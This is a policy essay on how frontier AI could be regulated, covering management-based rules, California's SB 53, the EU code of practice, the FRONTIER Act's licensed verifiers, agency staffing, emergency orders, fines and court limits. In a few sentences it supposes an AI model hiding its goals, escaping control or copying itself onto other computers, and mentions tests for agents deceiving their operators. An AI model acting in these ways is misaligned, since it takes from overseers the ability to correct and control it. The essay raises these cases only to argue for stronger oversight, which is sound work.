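Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based rules, which they compare to a leash because a person has to hold it. These rules would require a company to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, have people attack it before release, monitor it afterwards and let auditors see the records. Their example is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

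They make an exception for AI with a narrow, well-defined task. For example, they think automatic braking (also Levy and Perl's example) could reasonably face the same performance test as any other brake. They also accept specific rules for well-understood dangers in general-purpose models, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

This exception may also cover some general models, because a dangerous ability such as hacking can be narrow enough to test even when the model is general. The variety of AI is a good argument against a single score for overall safety, but a weaker one against a limit on hacking. The argument is also weaker for frontier developers, because there are few of them and they do similar work. However, nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe in advance, and Coglianese and Lazer's conditions favor management-based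 rules when output is hard to measure.

Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after food companies had to analyse their own hazards. These studies only indirectly support using such rules against catastrophic risk, because researchers could count the pollution and illnesses afterwards, which they cannot do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

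A company may also follow an inadequate plan. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may "go through the motions", and they call for audits. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its plan will miss a weak plan. For riskier systems, Coglianese and Crum would let regulators require approval of the plan itself, and someone would then have to decide what makes a plan adequate.

### Frameworks in California and Europe

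California's SB 53 leaves most of that decision to the developer. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models, reduces risks and protects its models from theft. The developer must then follow the framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. The law is management-based because it sets no maximum risk and does not require the state to approve the developer's thresholds.

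*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to learn. Companies have much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and use in later laws. The report adds that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. SB 53 does not require an independent audit. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Illinois later passed a similar bill, SB 315, that does.

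The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also mostly management-based, but stricter. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter covers models above the EU's compute threshold. A developer that signs it must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also set its own limits on acceptable risk, usually bring in outside evaluators, and hold back any model that exceeds those limits.

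The duty to hold back a model resembles a performance-based rule, except that the company chooses the limit. The EU's AI Office can question that choice, but the code gives it no common numerical limit to apply.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would add an outside judgment of whether the largest developers' safety measures are good enough. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, divides developers by size:

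| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Report on new models and on critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

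The framework would cover mostly the same topics as under SB 53, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for it and review them every year. The compliance auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but not a license, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

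The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would have the harder job of deciding whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

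Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected harm is $300 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well and on a forecast of benefits for which the company would probably supply much of the evidence.

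The standard also compares only totals, so a company could pass without adding a safeguard that is worth its cost. In this example, a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 billion in expected harm, but the definition wouldn't require the company to buy it because the model has already passed. A more profitable or useful model could also lawfully carry more risk, even if the people exposed to that risk received few of the benefits.

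According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier could see a developer's unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The office's summary includes no general duty to obtain a favorable assessment before releasing a model. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Depending on those rules, an unfavorable assessment that doesn't involve an emergency might stop a developer or only put pressure on it.

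Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, identifies a loophole in the size categories. A company could spend well over $10 billion on research before it sold anything. With little revenue, it would not need a verifier and might not need a compliance audit. King would apply the rules to any company that exceeds either the revenue or the spending threshold.

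The bill has changed several times. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had verifiers check compliance as well as adequacy for all large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill would have barred states from adding their own rules on frontier audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would leave stricter state laws in force, according to a revised summary from November 19, but that Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

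### A market for private regulators

King traces the idea of licensed verifiers to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was then also at OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that industry bodies have no democratic authority to decide which risks people should bear.

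Under their plan, the government would set the outcome and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition should encourage the regulators to invent better and cheaper methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. A regulator could also operate in several countries by getting a license in each.

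The plan works best when the government can measure the outcome. Hadfield and Clark give the example of how many fraudulent transactions a bank approves. If banks under one private regulator approve more fraud than banks under another, the government can see the difference within months and withdraw the first regulator's license. Hadfield and Clark also allow looser outcomes, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate for self-driving cars, but the government could still count the crashes.

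The FRONTIER Act's outcome is much harder to observe. Years could pass without a catastrophe whether the verifiers were strict or lenient, so competition might reward the verifier that was quickest, cheapest or easiest to satisfy. King argues that developers would avoid verifiers with a reputation for incompetence, and that the threat of losing a license would deter careless work. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, also stresses that the government could revoke licenses, and it approves of the bill not fixing one testing method in law. Both arguments depend on officials being able to recognize a bad assessment before a disaster exposes it.

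### Who pays the verifier?

Each very large developer would choose its own verifier. If eight companies qualified and three organizations held licenses, a verifier would have two or three clients and could lose a third or more of its income by offending one. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will still begin too late unless verification is truly independent and companies keep records as events happen.

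An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could copy the random assignment and the common fund. Rechecking would be harder, because a second verifier might honestly disagree with the first about the risk of catastrophe.

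Finding enough verifiers may be difficult too. King hopes to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from government AI institutes. The engineers would understand the models, but might still own shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews instead, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter because a verifier may need classified information to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

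To get a license, a verifier would have to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and its plan for keeping up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the verifier lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

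That exception is fair to a verifier whose advice a developer ignored, but it also gives verifiers a reason to list every fault they can think of. According to IAPP, the June draft would have gone further and shielded verifiers from liability. The official summary of the July bill mentions no such shield.

If there were only a few verifiers, the government might hesitate to revoke one's license, because that verifier's clients would have nobody to assess them. Utility commissions faced a similar problem when they punished companies whose services customers could not do without. The Under Secretary could reduce that dependence by licensing more verifiers than the market needs and having a second verifier repeat a random sample of assessments. If the two results differed greatly without explanation, officials would at least know to examine that assessment without waiting for a catastrophe.

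## What agency could run such rules?

Verifiers would still need a government office to license them, check their work and act on their warnings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which does comparable work for reactors, has about 2,800 employees and a budget of nearly $1 billion. No AI regulator is close to that size. Three smaller bodies already test or supervise frontier models, but only one can compel a developer to do anything.

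### The bodies that exist

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized it. A president could therefore close it without a new law.

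The UK AI Security Institute has more money and technical staff, but it too depends on developers' consent, because British law gives it no right to examine a model or power to stop a release.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Only some of its staff evaluate models, because others work on research funding and on promoting AI in Europe.

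| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2025 | A few dozen at most | More than 100 technical staff | About 125, for all its work |
| Money | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | About £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right to documents and to the model |
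| Power to compel | None | None | Can order changes, withdraw a model and impose fines |

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand a developer's documents. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, who may get access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model in the EU or take it off the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

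### Voluntary review in Washington

President Trump signed an executive order on AI in the first week of June 2026. It asks developers to submit frontier models to the government for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two sponsors of a draft AI bill. Participation is voluntary.

A developer may still find it hard to refuse. It may want government contracts or export licenses, and officials can criticize it publicly. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a legal order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. If this is right, developers face a licensing system with no published standard, no binding deadline for officials and no right of appeal.

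In September the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes these measures as largely voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has set no penalty for missing that deadline.

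### The proposals in Congress

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals below. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary of Commerce, with licensed verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | Introduced in July; Representative Trahan has since revised it |
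| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Binding standards; can block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, with independent verifiers | Approval needed before release | Announced by Senator Schiff as a bill |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Mandatory testing before release | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Gottheimer's plan | Government reviewers | Mandatory review | Proposal |
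| Cantwell's framework | NIST, with government and private testers | Standards, continuous testing and audits | Principles, no bill text |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | New charter authority | License to operate as an AI company | Framework, no bill text |

Two Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposed safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws. The sponsors released a full draft by December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

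Hashim and colleagues consider that draft the strongest of the Commerce Department bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. Compute is one such input, so this power is closer to the caps discussed in earlier sections than anything else before Congress. CAISI would still need a way to measure capability growth, and METR's intervals for a single model show how imprecise that measurement can be.

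Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, but independent organizations would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Representative Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally joined the revised one.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and have supercomputers and staff with security clearances. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in the department's testing program. The department would have 90 days to set up the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend a new agency. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI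 Risk Evaluation Act*, by a research group worried about superintelligence, adds that the department could consider nationalization. US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states that the bill's purpose is to let Congress base later regulation on test results. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the day the senators introduced the bill and the Senate sent it to committee.

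Senator Maria Cantwell would instead have NIST write standards. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that government experts might test whether AI systems can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because only the first kind of test may need classified information. Cantwell has left enforcement for later negotiations. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do mandatory reviews itself.

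The narrower ideas have a better chance of passing Congress. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

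### A standards body run by the industry

Another design would copy the electric grid's arrangement, with developers' engineers drafting safety standards for a government agency to approve. The engineers know their own systems, and the agency would not have to match their salaries. Developers that now avoid discussing how fast to proceed, for fear of antitrust law, could have those discussions under government supervision.

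The grid's voting system would be risky with so few companies. If six developers each had one vote and a standard needed two-thirds to pass, any three could block it. A company that is behind might vote against rules that slow its progress, and a company that is ahead might support rules that only it can afford. NERC, which has far more voters, took fourteen years to produce a strong cold-weather standard. An AI version would need seats for people outside the industry and an agency with the power to write the standard when a vote failed.

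### Forty-five days, then ninety

Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties concern plans, reports and audits. Its strongest power is the emergency order, which the July version sets out in detail. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
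2. The provisional order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order only by making a fresh finding.

A provisional order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days. Each order must explain what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

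The expiry dates protect developers from an official who never decides, but they also make a dangerous model legal again if the Secretary does nothing. Suppose a model hides its goals, and researchers need eight months to develop a reliable test for hidden goals. The Secretary would have to renew the order at least twice, each time making a new finding about a risk that nobody could yet measure.

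Anthropic has circulated a more restrictive draft, according to a Politico report that Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarizes. Under this draft, the Commerce Department could have a model suspended only by asking a federal judge in Washington and showing a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. A judge would be a better safeguard against political abuse than an expiry date. But judges need time to understand technical evidence, and there may not be time if a model is already copying itself onto other computers.

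Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed rules that would apply before an emergency. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that his November 30 outline includes risk assessments before training and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait resembles AI Futures Project's nine-month rule but is much shorter.

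### What a fine would cost

The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. One violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, or $3.65 billion under an emergency order. The EU's maximum rises with the size of the company:

| Annual revenue | $1 million a day for a year | $10 million a day for a year | EU maximum |
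|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | $365 million (21.5%) | $3.65 billion (215%) | $51 million (3%) |
| $5 billion | $365 million (7.3%) | $3.65 billion (73%) | $150 million (3%) |
| $50 billion | $365 million (0.73%) | $3.65 billion (7.3%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

The first row represents a company that barely qualifies as "very large" under the bill, which sets the threshold at more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a year-long violation, the ordinary US penalty is heavier than the EU's only for companies with revenue below about $12 billion. A company with revenue of $50 billion would have to break the US rule for about four years before it owed as much as the EU could demand in one fine.

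A penalty's percentage of revenue still doesn't show whether it would deter anyone. Suppose a company earns an extra $7 million in profit for each day it releases a model early. With a penalty of $1 million a day, it keeps $6 million of that even if officials are certain to catch it. With a penalty of $10 million a day, it still gains on average if its chance of paying is below 70 percent.

A law could also make the company surrender its profit, as California did with Edison's rewards. By the formula used earlier for Edison, the larger penalty would then deter the company if its chance of being caught were above 7/(7 + 10), or 41 percent. The threshold for the smaller penalty would be 7/(7 + 1), or 88 percent, so even $1 million a day could deter a company that expected to be caught.

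An early public release would almost certainly be detected. A company that secretly used a banned model for its own research would be much harder to catch and might gain more, so the larger penalty might not deter it. But the bill also makes willful violations of an emergency order a crime, and executives may fear prison more than a fine their shareholders pay.

The penalty also depends on how violations are counted. If ten unreported incidents are ten violations, the maximum is $10 million a day instead of $1 million. A court could impose much less than the maximum, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes $1 million a day the minimum. The sulfur dioxide program avoids this uncertainty by setting a fixed penalty for each excess ton.

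### Finding the staff and the money

The draft Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That is about ten times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor in 2024. If half the money paid for staff at $400,000 each per year, including offices and benefits, CAISI could employ 125 people.

The number of evaluators the agency needs depends on how long each review lasts. Suppose six developers each submit five new models or major updates a year. The agency would have two or three models under test at any time if reviews took 30 days, and seven or eight if they took 90. At 12 people per review, it would need about 30 evaluators for 30-day reviews and about 90 for 90-day reviews, plus staff to write standards, license verifiers and investigate incidents.

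Hiring them may be harder than funding their posts. Ordinary US civil service salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and a leading AI company can pay an experienced researcher several times as much. Congress lets some agencies, including financial regulators, pay more. An AI agency could also recruit people on leave from universities and bring in specialists for short periods. The UK institute has attracted researchers from leading companies by offering interesting work and early access to models, which suggests salary is not the only obstacle.

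Developers could pay for their own oversight. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority funded by charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would last ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need one from Congress. A 0.1 percent levy on revenue would be simpler, and would raise $100 million a year from companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion.

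The type of fee affects how the agency behaves. An agency that bills by the hour, as the NRC does, may be tempted to work slowly. A fixed fee for each model would remove that temptation but might encourage hurried work. A levy on companies' revenue would avoid both problems, but the agency's budget would then grow with the industry it was supposed to restrain. Congress could weaken this link by setting the budget first and then dividing the bill among the companies.

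### Whose side would the agency take?

A regulator's judgment may suffer if its parent agency has other interests in the technology. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promotion weakened its judgment, and Congress gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of the current bills would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which likewise promotes American business, or in the Energy Department, which wants AI for its own research.

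The Commerce Secretary, who would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, could also have a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry has not established that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case. But any official with the power to halt a product worth billions will face such questions, so the law should require disclosure and the sale of shares in the companies concerned.

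The July bill sets much more detailed conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers than for the Under Secretary who would license them. The bill lets the Under Secretary convene expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licenses.

A regulator can also come to depend on companies for information. If a developer supplies the test software, explains the results and employs the only people who understand the model, agency staff may adopt its view of the risk without noticing. This is especially likely for evaluators who work inside a company for years, which is partly why the NRC rotates its resident inspectors between plants. An agency that does some testing itself is better able to recognize a poor test by someone else. ARI (2026), a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would keep the main testing in government. Developers could choose an accredited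 verifier, but in the final phase the government would also assign one for each type of risk.

### When a deadline passes

A law that requires review before release must specify what happens if the agency does not finish the review in time. The model could go on sale automatically, or it could remain blocked until officials decide.

Under American law, a manufacturer has to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. Before 2016, it could start production if the agency didn't act within that period. Congress then required the EPA to decide on each chemical before production could begin. The EPA has since missed the 90-day deadline for many chemicals, and manufacturers complain about the backlog. The change protects the public from chemicals the EPA hasn't ruled on, but it makes companies wait when the agency is slow.

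A deadline can change an agency's decisions even if nothing happens automatically when it passes. The US Food and Drug Administration promises to finish most drug reviews within a set number of months, in return for fees from manufacturers. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data. The result is plausible, since reviewers in a hurry have less time to follow up a doubtful test.

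A 2024 Senate bill from Mitt Romney tried to reassure developers by giving the Commerce Department 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024). That presumption is reasonable for a small update to a familiar model, but it would be dangerous for a model that had already shown a new ability to attack other systems, because the developer could win approval by answering questions slowly. The agency could instead pause the 90-day limit while it waited for answers, allow one extension with published reasons, and release the model automatically only if earlier tests had found no serious danger.

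Deadlines for writing the rules need similar care. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. The Department of Energy once missed all 34 of its deadlines for appliance standards. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require developers to publish frameworks a year after the bill became law, even if the Under Secretary were late. But without the licensing rules, no verifier could get a license.

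Congress has a remedy for late rules. In 1984 it amended the hazardous waste law to ban the disposal of certain wastes on land from fixed dates unless the EPA had issued its own rules by then. This gave companies as much reason as anyone to want the rules finished, and the EPA largely met the schedule. An AI law could similarly impose a strict default standard if the agency misses its deadline.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If the time horizons of the best models kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that period. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, so the government could stop a model long before it had any standard for judging models.

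### What judges and presidents can change

For forty years, judges accepted a US agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. Owners of herring boats had objected to a rule that made them pay for the federal observers they had to carry. The fisheries law allowed observers but did not clearly say that these owners had to pay for them.

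The AI proposals could lead to disputes like the one in that case. If Congress orders developers to accept evaluators in their offices but doesn't say who pays them, a court may have to decide. A court may also have to interpret "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July version of the FRONTIER Act defines only as a "present or impending" risk. The Secretary could not count on a judge accepting the department's view of how soon "impending" is.

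An agency keeps more discretion where Congress expressly grants it. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to write criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would mainly check that the criteria were within the law and supported by good reasons. Courts still give weight to an agency's findings on technical facts. Congress should therefore state which terms the agency may define, including the metric and the test procedure, because a vague instruction to keep AI safe would invite years of litigation.

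Fines have also become harder to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would enforce the penalties. This fits the ruling but is slower than in the EU, where the European Commission can impose a fine itself and the developer then has to challenge it in court.

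The agency's independence from the president is also uncertain. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause. Many later commissions had the same protection. The Court has since narrowed that ruling. In 2020 it ruled that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in September 2025 it let Trump keep Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, out of office while it considered her case. Any AI agency Congress designs should be able to work even if the president can dismiss its leaders.

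The leading bills don't try to insulate the agency from politics. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be an appointee of the Commerce Secretary and could lose the job after any election. As another safeguard, the bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive safety reports and sue for the ordinary penalties, so a developer with allies in Washington could still face a suit from a state such as California. However, only the Secretary could issue an emergency order, so no state could issue one if the Secretary refused.

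### The case against a central regulator

Some supporters of oversight doubt that a government agency should do the testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers instead of a larger CAISI because adequate tests do not exist yet. It argues that a market for verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing those tests, while a government laboratory might settle on one method and keep it too long.

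The premise is right. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law for relying on evaluation and audit methods that nobody has developed. But private verifiers would lack those methods too. The government would also have to decide which verifiers to license, and it would need its own experts to do that well. The argument supports paying for many competing test developers, but it does not show that the agency can do without testers of its own.

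Opponents of licensing also fear that it would protect the largest companies. A developer with thousands of employees can afford a review that would ruin a small competitor. The FRONTIER Act answers most of this objection by placing its heaviest duties only on the largest developers. The objection applies more strongly to Jayapal's charter system, because even small AI companies would need federal permission to operate.

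The danger of political abuse is harder to address. An official who can block a model can also threaten to block it, perhaps to punish a company whose chief executive has criticized the president or to force changes in what its chatbot tells voters. The threat might never appear in a document a court could review. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and quick appeals would help, and so would testing by people the official cannot easily replace. Officials can already influence releases through private requests, with none of those protections. A statute that grants narrow powers could leave a president less room for abuse than this informal system does.

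Others would leave more of the work to the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls them "laboratories of democracy" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replies that companies need consistent rules across the country and that conflicting laws hurt small ones most. Fiefia would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. State laws on publishing safety plans can differ without much harm, but fifty test laboratories would compete for the same few experts, and most would lack the security clearances needed to test whether AI systems can help with weapons. A federal agency could do that testing and share its results, and states could still ask for more.
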